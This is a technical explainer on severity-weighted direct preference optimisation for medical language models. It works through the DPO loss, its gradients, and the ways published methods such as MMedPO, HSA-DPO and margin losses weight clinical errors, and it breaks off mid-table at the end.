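# Severity-weighted preference optimisation: when weighting errors by clinical importance helps or harms a language model

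## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and severity scores

Severity-weighted preference optimisation is a way of training language models in which some mistakes count more than others. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a simpler way to train a model to give the answers people prefer. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and one marked worse, and shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one. Standard DPO gives every pair the same weight. Because medical errors vary greatly in their consequences, several research groups since about 2024 have attached a number to each pair, or to the worse answer in it, and used that number to change how strongly the pair affects training. Whether this helps depends a good deal on what the number measures.

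Suppose a training set includes a question about the usual dose of methotrexate tablets for an adult with rheumatoid arthritis. A good answer might be 15 mg by mouth once a week, and the training set pairs it with two worse ones. One gives 15 mg once a day, an overdose that can shut down the bone marrow and has killed patients. The other gives the right dose and schedule in clumsy English. Plain DPO adds the losses from both pairs to the total with the same coefficient, and the data don't record that one error could be lethal while the other is only a matter of style.

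Medical training sets do mix errors in this way. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, applied DPO to two small open models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B. For diagnosis and treatment questions from medical board examinations, they used the official answer as the preferred one and a randomly chosen wrong option as the dispreferred one, which could be a near miss or a dangerous treatment. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) built 21,210 pairs from intensive-care nursing notes, ranking expert-checked GPT versions above Mistral versions, and both above the nurses' original notes. Much of the difference between the better and worse versions must be in abbreviation and layout. In *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports*, a language model grades draft reports for accuracy and completeness,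 and a draft below the cut-off becomes the dispreferred answer. A typical error is attributing a gallbladder measurement to the gallstones. The resulting pair does not record how far below the cut-off the draft fell.

Plain DPO can still be useful on such data. Savage and colleagues found that DPO raised accuracy on the examination questions from 28% after supervised fine-tuning (training on good answers alone) to 36% for Llama3, and from 33% to 40% for Mistral. Summaries of discharge notes improved slightly, but GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results, so part of that gain may reflect resemblance to GPT-4. Results were mixed for sorting patient messages by urgency, arguably the task in which a mistake leads most directly to harm. Llama3's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.79 to 0.91, while Mistral's fell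 from 0.87 to 0.85.

### The loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻. DPO uses two copies of the model. One is the model in training, π_θ. The other is the reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. The log-ratio of an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero if training has left the answer's probability alone, and positive if training has made the answer more likely. The preference gap Δ is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred one:

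Δ = log[π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

The loss for one pair is

−log σ(βΔ)

and training minimises its average over all pairs. Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β governs how far the trained model drifts from the reference model: a larger β holds it closer. *DxDirector*, which uses DPO for step-by-step diagnosis, gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range. Fan and colleagues used 0.1.

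Δ measures change from the reference model, so the loss can fall while a dangerous answer remains more probable than the safe one. Suppose the reference model makes the daily methotrexate dose, which is an overdose, a hundred times as probable as the weekly one, and training cuts that to ten times. Then Δ = log 10, or about 2.3, and the loss has gone down, although the model is still more likely to give the overdose.

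### Where the loss comes from

Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from two older ingredients. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical account of choices between two things, gives each answer a hidden reward r and makes the probability of choosing one answer over another depend only on the difference:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = e^(r(y⁺)) / (e^(r(y⁺)) + e^(r(y⁻))) = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

Equal rewards mean a coin toss. A difference of 3 means that people choose the better answer about 95% of the time.

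The other ingredient is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure that DPO replaces. There, engineers first fit a separate reward model to human choices and then train the language model to earn a high expected reward, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy that maximises this penalised reward has an exact form:

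π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it impractical to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x), where the Z term is the same for both answers in a pair. Subtracting one reward from the other therefore cancels the Z term and leaves βΔ. The Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice is then σ(βΔ), and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Fitting the language model by minimising this loss amounts to fitting the reward model directly.

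The loss also doesn't account for how much is at stake in a choice. It is derived from a Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward difference reflects how consistently people choose one answer over another. If every clinician picks the weekly dose over the daily one, and the well-written answer over the clumsy one, the two reward differences are equally large.

Real clinicians' choices are an even weaker guide to safety than that example suggests. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blinded choices by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored answers for harmlessness from −2 to +2. GPT-OSS 120B ranked first on Bradley–Terry strength, but 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were failing (−1 or lower). Llama3.3 70B ranked close to the bottom, with 6.8% failing. The models did not all face the same mix of cases, so these rates are only roughly comparable.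 In the within-pair analysis, which is stronger evidence, length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than accuracy and harmlessness did.

### The gradient

Training changes the model along the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of its parameters raises the loss fastest, taken in reverse. For one pair the gradient is

−β σ(−βΔ) · [∇log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻|x)]

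Each step therefore pushes the preferred answer up and the dispreferred answer down, both with strength βσ(−βΔ). The factor σ(−βΔ) is the probability that the current model, read as a Bradley–Terry judge, would still assign to the wrong choice. Some values, with β = 0.1 in the last column:

| βΔ | Loss | Factor σ(−βΔ) | Push βσ(−βΔ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.953 | 0.095 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
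| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.0047 |

At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so Δ is zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair, whether the error is an overdose or a clumsy sentence. By the time a pair reaches βΔ = 3, the factor has fallen to about a tenth of that. With β = 0.1, this requires Δ = 30. Small shifts can add up to that total because an answer's log-probability is the sum over its tokens (word pieces). If both answers have 150 tokens, an average shift of 0.1 per token is enough, up for the preferred answer and down for the rejected one.

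Pairs have equal coefficients in the loss, but a pair's pull on the model shrinks as the model learns the preference. Rafailov and colleagues regard this built-in weighting as important because they found that the language model could degenerate without it. The weighting doesn't depend on harm, though it may sometimes favour the more dangerous pair by accident. The overdose differs from the correct answer by perhaps one word, "day" instead of "week", and the shared words before it cancel exactly in Δ. The clumsy answer differs in many places, so its gap may open faster, and the dangerous pair would then keep a high weighting factor for longer. Once the model has learned the dangerous pair, even a threefold severity weight would raise its factor only from 0.047 to 0.14, well below the 0.5 of a new pair about punctuation.

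A label on a whole answer also doesn't identify which part of the answer matters. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) makes this criticism of DPO on medical reports, where critical findings sit among clinically meaningless variations in phrasing. The loss acts on the probabilities of complete answers and has no separate term for critical findings.

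### Severity, relevance, difficulty and reliability

A score for a preference pair can stand for at least four different things, and papers in this area often blur them.

Severity is the harm that could follow if somebody acted on the error. It depends on the correct answer as well as on the text. For example, "once a day" is fine for many drugs but can be fatal for methotrexate. Severity can change even when the number of errors barely changes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, graded misreadings of medical images as minor or severe. In one DPO-trained model, the share of image captions with severe misreadings fell from more than 80% to 50%, while the share with minor ones rose from 7.5% to about 30%. Counting faulty captions without grading them would have shown a drop from 90% to roughly 80%.

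Clinical relevance is how medically meaningful and specific an answer is. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *MMedPO*, give the example of a dispreferred answer that reports "a gallstone in the right lobe of the lung". They argue that a model can easily tell such an answer from a correct one, so it learns little from the pair. The error could still be grave for a patient, for instance if the model reported it instead of a real lung lesion. The pair might therefore score near the top of the scale for severity and near the bottom for relevance.

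Difficulty is how hard the pair currently is for the model. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, contrast a script that lacks a whole computation step with one that has a single wrong unit-conversion constant, which is much harder to spot. They score a pair as one minus the normalised difference between the two answers' probabilities, |p⁺ − p⁻|/(p⁺ + p⁻). Equal probabilities give 1, and the lung gallstone, which a competent model would almost never write, gives something near 0. DPO's own factor, by contrast, gives even an absurd error a full push at first, because Δ starts at zero. Ming and colleagues' score ignores the sign of the difference, so a wrong script that the model rates nine times as probable as the right one scores only 0.2. They compensate by adding ordinary fine-tuning on the correct script wherever the score is low.

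A label's reliability is how likely it is that the preferred answer really is the better one. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, asked two commercial models to check 8,386 pairs of general image descriptions. A pair passed if either model approved it. With written criteria alone, 568 pairs failed. When two worked examples were added to the instructions, 1,254 of the same pairs failed, so an estimate of reliability can depend on the instructions given to the checking models.

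### Who or what assigns the scores

Clinicians are the obvious source of severity scores, but their annotations are expensive. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of harmful medical advice, uses 12,747 expert annotations of 4,249 management options, an average of three per option. It is designed to test models, but a severity-weighted training set would need the same kind of judgements.

*Beyond Seeing* takes its severity grades from an existing set of annotations, which score minor errors 1, moderate errors 2 and major errors 3. An answer's score is the average over its errors, so an answer with one major and two minor errors scores 1.67, while an answer with a single moderate error scores 2. Alqahtani and colleagues, who wrote the paper, caution that the scale is not a calibrated measure of real-world risk. Language models are cheaper than human graders. For medical answers, *No-Harm-Jury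 A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses a panel of them, which made 99,715 separate scorings of 2,849 answers, although the paper also cites evidence that such judges barely agree on absolute scores.

MMedPO also uses medical language models, but to score a different quantity. The first model gives the dispreferred answer a score between 0 and 1, and each later model either accepts the score it receives or replaces it. If the models do not agree within the permitted rounds, the final score is the average. The scoring instructions cover clinical value, with emphasis on relevance and specificity, but not harm. The models receive the question and the dispreferred answer without the image or the correct answer. This seriously limits the score as a measure of severity, because the sentence "there is no collapsed lung" is harmless for one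 X-ray and potentially fatal for another, and a model that sees only the text cannot tell which.

For other pairs in MMedPO, the score comes from an image tool that locates disease in a scan. Zhu and colleagues add random noise to the located region, treat the noisy scan as the dispreferred input, and use the tool's confidence in the location as the score. They also call this score clinical relevance, but by their own reasoning it is closer to a measure of the pair's reliability, because they worry that noise in the wrong place makes a bad training pair. A harmless old scar with a sharp outline could score higher than a faint tumour.

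## Four places where a severity score can enter the loss

A severity score can multiply the DPO loss of the whole pair, multiply only the dispreferred answer's log-ratio, raise the preference gap that the pair has to reach, or apply to single words. Papers usually describe these options as giving serious errors more attention, but each option changes the gradient differently. With one published scoring rule, the loss can push the model away from a serious error less strongly than plain DPO would.

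A worked example with one pair shows the differences. Here a is the log-ratio of the preferred answer and b is that of the dispreferred answer, so Δ = a − b. If β = 0.1 and training has reached a = 2 and b = −3, the preferred answer is about seven times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the dispreferred answer is about a twentieth as probable. This gives βΔ = 0.5, so plain DPO's factor is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. In the table, w is a pair weight, S is a severity score and λ is a constant that sets the margin's size. The last two columns leave out the common multiplier β.

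| Form | Loss for one pair | Setting | Push on preferred answer | Push on dispreferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −log σ(β[a − b]) | none | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Pair weight | −w log σ(β[a − b]) | w = 3 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Rejected-term weight | −log σ(β[a − S·b]) | S = 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Rejected-term weight | −log σ(β[a − S·b]) | S = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Severity margin | −log σ(β[a − b − λS]) | λ = 0.5, S = 1 | 0.389 | 0.389 |

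### A weight on the whole pair

The simplest option multiplies the pair's loss by w. The gradient keeps its direction and changes only in size:

−wβ σ(−βΔ) · [∇log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻|x)]

A pair with a weight of 3 adds as much to the total loss as three unweighted copies would. The weight triples both the push towards the correct answer and the push away from the wrong one. Because w is outside the logarithm, it does not change the Bradley–Terry model inside, and the prompt-level constant log Z(x) still cancels.

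MMedPO uses this form with its clinical relevance scores. Zhu and colleagues first rescale the scores, because overly small weights would shrink the loss and leave the model undertrained. They then clip the weights to the range 0.75 to 1.25. The most heavily weighted pair therefore counts at most 1.67 times as much as the least, a much milder weighting than in the worked example. At the first training step, the factor is between 0.375 and 0.625 instead of 0.5.

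The published rescaling rule subtracts a mean from each score and divides by a measure of spread, with the mean set to 1 and the variance to 0.1. The medical language models score answers between 0 and 1, so the rule, taken literally, would make every rescaled score zero or negative, and clipping would then set all of those weights to 0.75. Presumably Zhu and colleagues mean that the rescaled scores have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1. If so, and if the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 43% of pairs would be at one of the two clipping limits.

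A pair weight can also measure something non-clinical. Ming and colleagues put a difficulty score in the same place in the loss. Their score depends on the current model, so a pair's weight changes during training, whereas MMedPO fixes its weights before training starts.

### A weight on the dispreferred answer alone

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, put the score inside the loss. Their method, Hallucination Severity-Aware DPO (HSA-DPO), trains models that describe images. A hallucination here is a statement that the image does not support. S multiplies the dispreferred answer's log-ratio and nothing else, which gives the gradient

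−β σ(−β[a − S·b]) · [∇log π_θ(y⁺|x) − S ∇log π_θ(y⁻|x)]

S appears twice, and the two effects can oppose each other. A larger S in front of the second gradient strengthens the push against the wrong answer, while S inside σ changes a factor that both answers share. In the worked pair b is negative, so S = 3 raises the bracketed term, after multiplication by β, from 0.5 to 1.1, and the shared factor drops to 0.25. The push against the wrong answer is three times that, 0.75, which is about double its value in plain DPO. The push towards the correct answer is 0.25, a third less than in plain DPO. A higher severity score therefore makes the model learn the correct answer more slowly, at least once the wrong answer's probability has begun to fall.

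The extra push against the wrong answer doesn't last either. Inside the loss, S multiplies any fall in that answer's log-ratio, so a severe pair reaches a low loss sooner. With a = 0 and b = −30, the push on the wrong answer is 0.091 for S = 0.5, 0.047 for S = 1 and 0.0004 for S = 3. The ordering has reversed by this stage, so the most severe error gets the smallest push.

The severity score S also affects text that the two answers share. In plain DPO, the log-ratios of the words before the first difference cancel. Here they enter once with a plus sign and S times with a minus sign, which leaves a coefficient of 1 − S. The two methotrexate answers, for example, both begin "15 mg by mouth once a". With S = 3, training would lower the probability of that correct opening along with that of the fatal "day", while with S = 0.5 it would raise the probability of the opening. This could matter a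 good deal in HSA-DPO, where a rewriting model produces each preferred answer by correcting the dispreferred one, so the two probably share much of their text.

### The constant that no longer cancels

The same 1 − S turns up when one tries to derive the loss from a reward model. Xiao and colleagues describe their change as applying the severity score to DPO's implicit reward. In DPO's derivation the two rewards are r⁺ = βa + β log Z(x) and r⁻ = βb + β log Z(x), and their difference is free of Z. If S multiplies r⁻ first, the subtraction gives

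r⁺ − S·r⁻ = β(a − S·b) + (1 − S)β log Z(x)

HSA-DPO's loss contains the first term on the right but omits the second, which is zero for every prompt only if S = 1. This is an inference from the algebra; Xiao and colleagues do not report it.

The omitted term can be large. Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference model gives half its probability to answers with reward 0 and half to answers with reward 0.3. With β = 0.1, Z = 0.5 + 0.5e³, or about 10.5, and log Z is about 2.36. For S = 3, the omitted term is −0.47, compared with 1.1 for the term the loss keeps in the worked pair.

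A more basic difficulty is that the weighted difference r⁺ − S·r⁻ depends on which answers are assigned zero reward. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing in a Bradley–Terry model, but if S = 0.5 it raises the weighted difference by 5. HSA-DPO in effect assigns zero reward to any answer whose probability is the same as under the reference model. This may work well enough in practice, but the loss is no longer the negative log-likelihood of observed choices under DPO's model, so it has to be justified by experiments.

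### How averaging dilutes a serious error

HSA-DPO takes its scores from a detection model, which Xiao and colleagues trained on annotations by GPT-4 and GPT-4V. The model grades each sentence of an answer on a scale from 1 (minor) to 3 (major), which Alqahtani and colleagues later reused. A sentence without hallucinations scores 0. S is the average over all the sentences in the answer, including those that score 0. Xiao and colleagues use an average to guard against length bias, because a sum would tend to give longer answers higher scores.

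Averaging severity across sentences can give a serious error less weight than a minor one. A six-sentence description that invents a central object in one sentence and is correct in the other five has a score of S = 3/6 = 0.5. At the first training step, when a and b are both zero, the push against this answer is 0.25, half of what plain DPO would apply. A one-sentence answer with a single minor error has S = 1 and receives the full 0.5. If the same rule were applied to X-ray reports, a six-sentence report that invented a collapsed lung would get half the correction of a one-line report with a minor error.

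Xiao and colleagues want answers with more severe hallucinations to receive stronger penalties. Early in training, this holds between two answers of the same length. But the penalty is stronger than in plain DPO only if S exceeds 1, which takes more than six points of error in a six-sentence answer. Two major errors in such an answer only make the penalty equal to plain DPO's.

Alqahtani and colleagues ran HSA-DPO with its released scores, but their own variant averages only the graded errors. It gives the six-sentence answer a 3, and adding correct sentences would not change that score. Minor errors can still dilute a major one. Using the highest score in the answer would prevent dilution by either correct sentences or minor errors, but it would ignore the number of errors.

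### A margin that grows with severity

A margin leaves both log-ratios as they are and requires a larger gap between them. This approach goes back to Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. Their objection to plain DPO is that it uses the order of two answers and ignores how much better one is than the other. Their loss is

−log σ(βΔ − m)

where the offset m is α·f(score of y⁺ − score of y⁻). The function f increases with the score difference, and α controls the strength of the effect.

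This loss has an exact probabilistic meaning. The Bradley–Terry model can be derived by adding random noise to each answer's reward and choosing the answer with the higher total, where the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. Amini and colleagues prove that σ(βΔ − m) is the probability that the preferred answer's noisy reward exceeds the other's by more than m. Both rewards keep a coefficient of 1, so log Z(x) cancels as before. Amini and colleagues also connect the loss to the softmax margin, a technique from 2010 that penalises costly outputs more heavily.

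The gradient is

−β σ(m − βΔ) · [∇log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻|x)]

A margin, like a pair weight, scales the push on both answers equally. But the factor σ(m − βΔ) cannot exceed 1, and it starts at 0.5 without a margin, so a margin can at most double it at the start. A margin has more influence later, because it delays the point at which the push fades.

Amini and colleagues used substantial offsets. In one experiment, they trained a model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying rewards between 0 and 2. The offset was the logarithm of the reward difference. Two reviews whose rewards differ by 1.9 get an offset of 0.64 and a starting factor of 0.66, while a difference of 0.1 gives an offset of −2.3 and a starting factor of 0.09. A negative offset makes the pair easier to satisfy than in plain DPO, so part of the method's effect may come from nearly ignoring pairs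 with similar rewards.

When f was the logarithm, models reached rewards of around 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, but they needed a divergence of about 1 to do so when the offset was the raw reward difference. Higher values of α could increase rewards, but again with more divergence.

### How large the margin is in practice

Alqahtani and colleagues' severity margin follows the same idea but puts the margin inside the multiplication by β:

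−log σ(β[Δ − λS])

S is the average severity score divided by 3, so it runs from 0 to 1. With the paper's settings of λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the margin shifts the number inside σ by only 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, even for the worst possible score.

That margin is too small to have much effect. At the start of training, it raises the factor for a major error from 0.5 to 0.5125. The factor for a minor error is 0.5042, less than 2% lower. In the worked pair, the factor rises from 0.378 to 0.389. The ratio of the factor to its plain DPO value grows during training but never exceeds e^0.05, or about 1.05. If the margin runs produced clearly different results from plain DPO, the margin would be an unlikely cause, especially because Alqahtani and colleagues also changed the training pairs.

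The position of β accounts for much of this. If the same 0.5 were outside the multiplication by β, as in Amini and colleagues' formula, a major error would start with a factor of 0.62. With the margin inside, λ would have to be about 11 for the factor to start at 0.75. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives β and the exact formula.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, also put the margin inside β, but with λ = 100. Their score is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the dispreferred one is hallucinated, and 0 if both are factual or both are hallucinated. Before training, they swap the two answers wherever the original label favours a hallucinated answer over a factual one. Because the score reflects only factuality, naming the wrong capital city counts as much as recommending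 a lethal dose.

If β is 0.1, λ = 100 shifts the number inside σ by 10, which is 200 times the largest shift in Alqahtani and colleagues' runs. The factor starts at almost exactly 1 and stays above 0.95 until Δ reaches about 70, whereas in plain DPO it has already dropped to 0.047 at Δ = 30. So large a margin practically removes, for the pairs it applies to, the decline in the factor as Δ grows that Rafailov and colleagues considered important.

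Chaduvula and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 100 and don't report a collapse. The gap between the model's implicit rewards for preferred and dispreferred answers widened as λ rose. When they tested the margin without the swapping step, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers graded as hallucinated fell from 30.2% under plain DPO to 15.0%, while Gemma-2-9B's share fell only from 9.2% to 8.8%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the answers, so the gains may partly reflect how that model classifies hallucinations. Still, the Qwen result suggests that a margin can matter when it is large enough.

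### Weights on single words

Pair weights, rejected-term weights and margins all act on whole answers, so they don't control which words the model changes. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) presents this as a central weakness of DPO for medical models that read images, and argues that DPO places little reward on medical phrases. Developers often use a reference report as the preferred answer and the model's own output as the dispreferred one, and the two differ systematically in length and structure. The model can then learn to tell them apart by style, so its preference accuracy rises while its clinical accuracy stalls. A pair weight of 3 would triple the push towards the reference's style along with any push towards the correct finding.

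Token weights can direct the push to the clinical content. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, wanted a chest X-ray model to stop referring to earlier scans that it had never received. They gave each token in a relevant line a weight of 1 and every other token a weight γ between 0 and 1. An answer's log-ratio then becomes a weighted sum over its tokens:

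Σ_t c_t · log[π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)], with c_t = 1 or γ

Here y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. The weighted sums replace a and b in the DPO loss. Writing Δ_c for the weighted gap, the gradient is

−β σ(−βΔ_c) · [Σ_t c_t ∇log π_θ(y⁺_t|x, y⁺_<t) − Σ_t c_t ∇log π_θ(y⁻_t|x, y⁻_<t)]

Setting γ = 1 gives plain DPO, and setting γ = 0 drops the other tokens from the loss. Banerjee and colleagues tried γ = 0, 0.5 and 1.

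Suppose the answers in the worked pair differ in a dose word, which contributes 0.5 to the preferred answer's log-ratio of 2 and −1 to the dispreferred answer's log-ratio of −3. With γ = 0, the weighted gap is 1.5, so the push is 0.463 on the dose words and zero on all other words. With γ = 0.5, the gap is 3.25, and the push is 0.42 on the dose words and 0.21 on the others.

GPT-4 selected the relevant lines in the 19,806 training reports. It copied lines that didn't mention an earlier scan and rewrote lines that partly depended on one, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". It left lines that had no meaning apart from the comparison out of the preferred version. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to earlier scans. A missed reference appears unchanged in both versions, so training does little to discourage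 it at any value of γ.

Banerjee and colleagues chose token weights because they were concerned that plain DPO penalises all the correct text in a dispreferred report. This concern doesn't apply to text before the first edited line, which cancels for any value of γ because both the text and its context are the same in the two reports. γ matters only for unchanged lines after the first edit, where the preceding text differs between the reports.

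Their weights separate relevant lines from irrelevant ones, so severity weighting would also need a harm grade for each line. Xiao and colleagues' detection model already grades every sentence, but HSA-DPO averages the grades into one number and loses the location of the error. If the grades were used as token weights, a major error would keep its weight of 3 however long the report was. The developer would also have to decide how to weight the corrected sentence in the preferred answer.

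A token-weighted loss can also be derived from a reinforcement-learning objective. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put token weights in the objective's KL penalty and scale them to average 1 within each answer. The term β log Z(x) is then the same for both answers and cancels. The solution is only near-optimal, and they analyse the error separately. They take their weights from attention, an internal measure of which tokens a model draws on, recorded while the model judges which of two answers is better. Words such as "True", "No" and "Neutral" rank among the highest. These weights reflect a token's influence on a judgement of general quality, so a lethal dose may not get a high weight.

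A similar change to the KL penalty would nearly repair the rejected-term weight. Suppose the penalty has a coefficient of 1 for correct answers and S for wrong ones. Solving for the best policy then gives

r⁺ − r⁻ = β(a − S·b) + β(1 − S)

and Z has gone, leaving only a known constant. This too is an inference and not a published defence of HSA-DPO. It also changes what S means. S now multiplies the cost of moving away from the reference model, so for the same reward a more severe error stays closer to its original probability. Huang and colleagues face the same issue with their most important tokens and acknowledge that it may seem counterintuitive. Their defence is that those tokens dominate the reward and are therefore the most exposed to over-optimisation. That argument is less persuasive for a lethal dose, which a developer would presumably want to make as improbable as possible.

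## Theory: what weighting changes in the trained model

A gradient describes only one step of training. The preference the model finally learns also depends on how often the judges disagree, how long training lasts and whether the model has enough capacity to fit every pair. If judges disagree about the same two answers, a weight based on the losing answer's severity changes the target preference. If the same answer always wins, no positive weight changes the target preference, and weighting affects only how fast the model moves towards it and which pairs prevail when they conflict.

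### The optimum when judges disagree

Suppose many clinicians compare answers A and B to one prompt, and a fraction p of them choose A. Each choice becomes a preference pair, weighted by the severity of the answer that lost. A pair that A wins has weight s_B, the severity of B, and a pair that B wins has weight s_A. Let Δ be the log-ratio of A minus that of B, whichever wins, and write z for βΔ. The average loss is then

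L(z) = −p·s_B·log σ(z) − (1 − p)·s_A·log σ(−z)

Its slope is −p·s_B·σ(−z) + (1 − p)·s_A·σ(z). Setting the slope to zero and using σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z gives the best fit:

βΔ = logit p + log(s_B/s_A)

Here logit p means log[p/(1 − p)]. Plain DPO has only the first term, so its best fit reproduces the clinicians' choices exactly. Weighting multiplies the odds in favour of A by s_B/s_A. The table shows this for a severity ratio of 3 and for 1.67, the largest ratio that MMedPO's clipped weights allow.

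| Share choosing A | s_B/s_A | Odds for A after weighting | Fitted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 12 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

Weighting strengthens the existing preference when A has 80% support, but reverses the majority preference when A has 40%. Even the mild ratio of 1.67 is just large enough to reverse it. In general, A overtakes B once s_B/s_A exceeds (1 − p)/p.

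The extra term acts as a margin. Amini and colleagues' offset loss has the same optimum if the offset is log(s_B/s_A) when A wins and the negative of that when B wins. A severity ratio of 3 gives an offset of 1.10, about 22 times the largest shift in Alqahtani and colleagues' margin runs.

If the clinicians' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, logit p is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Weighting by the loser's severity then amounts to subtracting log s from the reward of every answer, and a fully flexible model would settle at

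π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) · s(y)^(−1/β)

This is an inference from the loss, but it fits a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). Under that theorem, the best DPO policy puts more probability on answers that are more common among the preferred answers than among the dispreferred ones. Giving extra weight to a dispreferred answer with a severe error has the same effect as adding copies of it to the dispreferred side.

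The exponent −1/β makes the result very sensitive to the scores. With β = 0.1, tripling an answer's severity divides its relative probability by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. In the 40% case, plain DPO's optimum would make A about 58 times less probable relative to B than under the reference model, while the weighted optimum would make it 1,024 times more probable. Training normally stops long before the gaps grow that large, but with weighting it pushes the model towards A instead of B.

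### When a reversed majority is the right result

Suppose a patient writes about chest pain. Answer A tells the patient to go to the emergency department now, and answer B advises waiting until morning. 40% of clinicians choose A. An unnecessary trip has severity 1 and a missed heart attack has severity 3. If 40% is a fair estimate of the chance that the patient needs urgent care, the expected harm is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for B. The weighted loss favours A, the safer answer, although most clinicians chose B.

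This is the standard rule of cost-sensitive learning, which Charles Elkan set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, even when another option is more probable. In the example, A is the better choice whenever p exceeds s_A/(s_A + s_B), which is 0.25.

The argument holds only if p is the probability that A is correct. If the 60% who chose B had already considered the danger of a missed heart attack and judged it too remote to justify a trip, weighting counts that danger twice. If they chose B because it was better written, p isn't a clinical probability, although one could still argue that safety should override style.

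The ratios between severities also have to be meaningful. Grades of 1, 2 and 3 put minor, moderate and major errors in the right order, but so would 1, 10 and 100, and the optimum depends on the ratio. Alqahtani and colleagues' caution that their scale is not a calibrated measure of risk therefore matters here. HSA-DPO's scale gives zero to an answer without hallucinations. If a developer used such grades to weight each pair by its losing answer, every vote against an error-free answer would drop out of the loss.

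Elkan recommended training a classifier on unmodified data and weighting the possible errors afterwards, when choosing between options. That way the weights don't distort the estimated probabilities, and they can be changed without retraining. A language model that writes free text has no single threshold to adjust, which is a reasonable motive for weighting errors by severity during training. However, a system that drafts several answers and then picks one could follow Elkan's advice.

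### Weights that ignore the winner

Some weights are the same whichever answer wins, such as how dangerous the topic is or the absolute difference between the two answers' severities. With such a weight w, the loss is w[−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z)], which is still minimised at z = logit p. Increasing w gives the pair more influence on training but doesn't change the preference the model is trained towards.

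That result assumes the model can fit each comparison separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a counterexample with three answers and a model too restricted to match every preference. Even with unlimited data and exact optimisation, the relative number of comparisons for each pair of answers determines whether DPO learns the desired ordering, its opposite, or nothing. A weight works like a change in those numbers, so a winner-blind weight can change the outcome in this counterexample. It is unclear how often large language models are restricted in this way.

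### Data in which the same answer always wins

Medical preference sets are often one-sided. Savage and colleagues always used the official examination answer as the preferred response, and HSA-DPO always uses the corrected description. With such data, p = 1, logit p is infinite, and the loss −w log σ(z) keeps falling as z grows, so the target is an unbounded gap for any positive weight w. Adding a severity margin m doesn't make the target finite, because −log σ(z − m) also has no minimum.

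Weights still change how fast a pair's gap grows. If one pair's gap z could move independently of the others, training with weight w in very small steps would follow dz/dt = w·σ(−z), where t measures the amount of training. If z starts at 0, the solution satisfies z + e^z = 1 + w·t.

| Training t | βΔ with w = 1 | βΔ with w = 3 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 3.32 | 1.14 |
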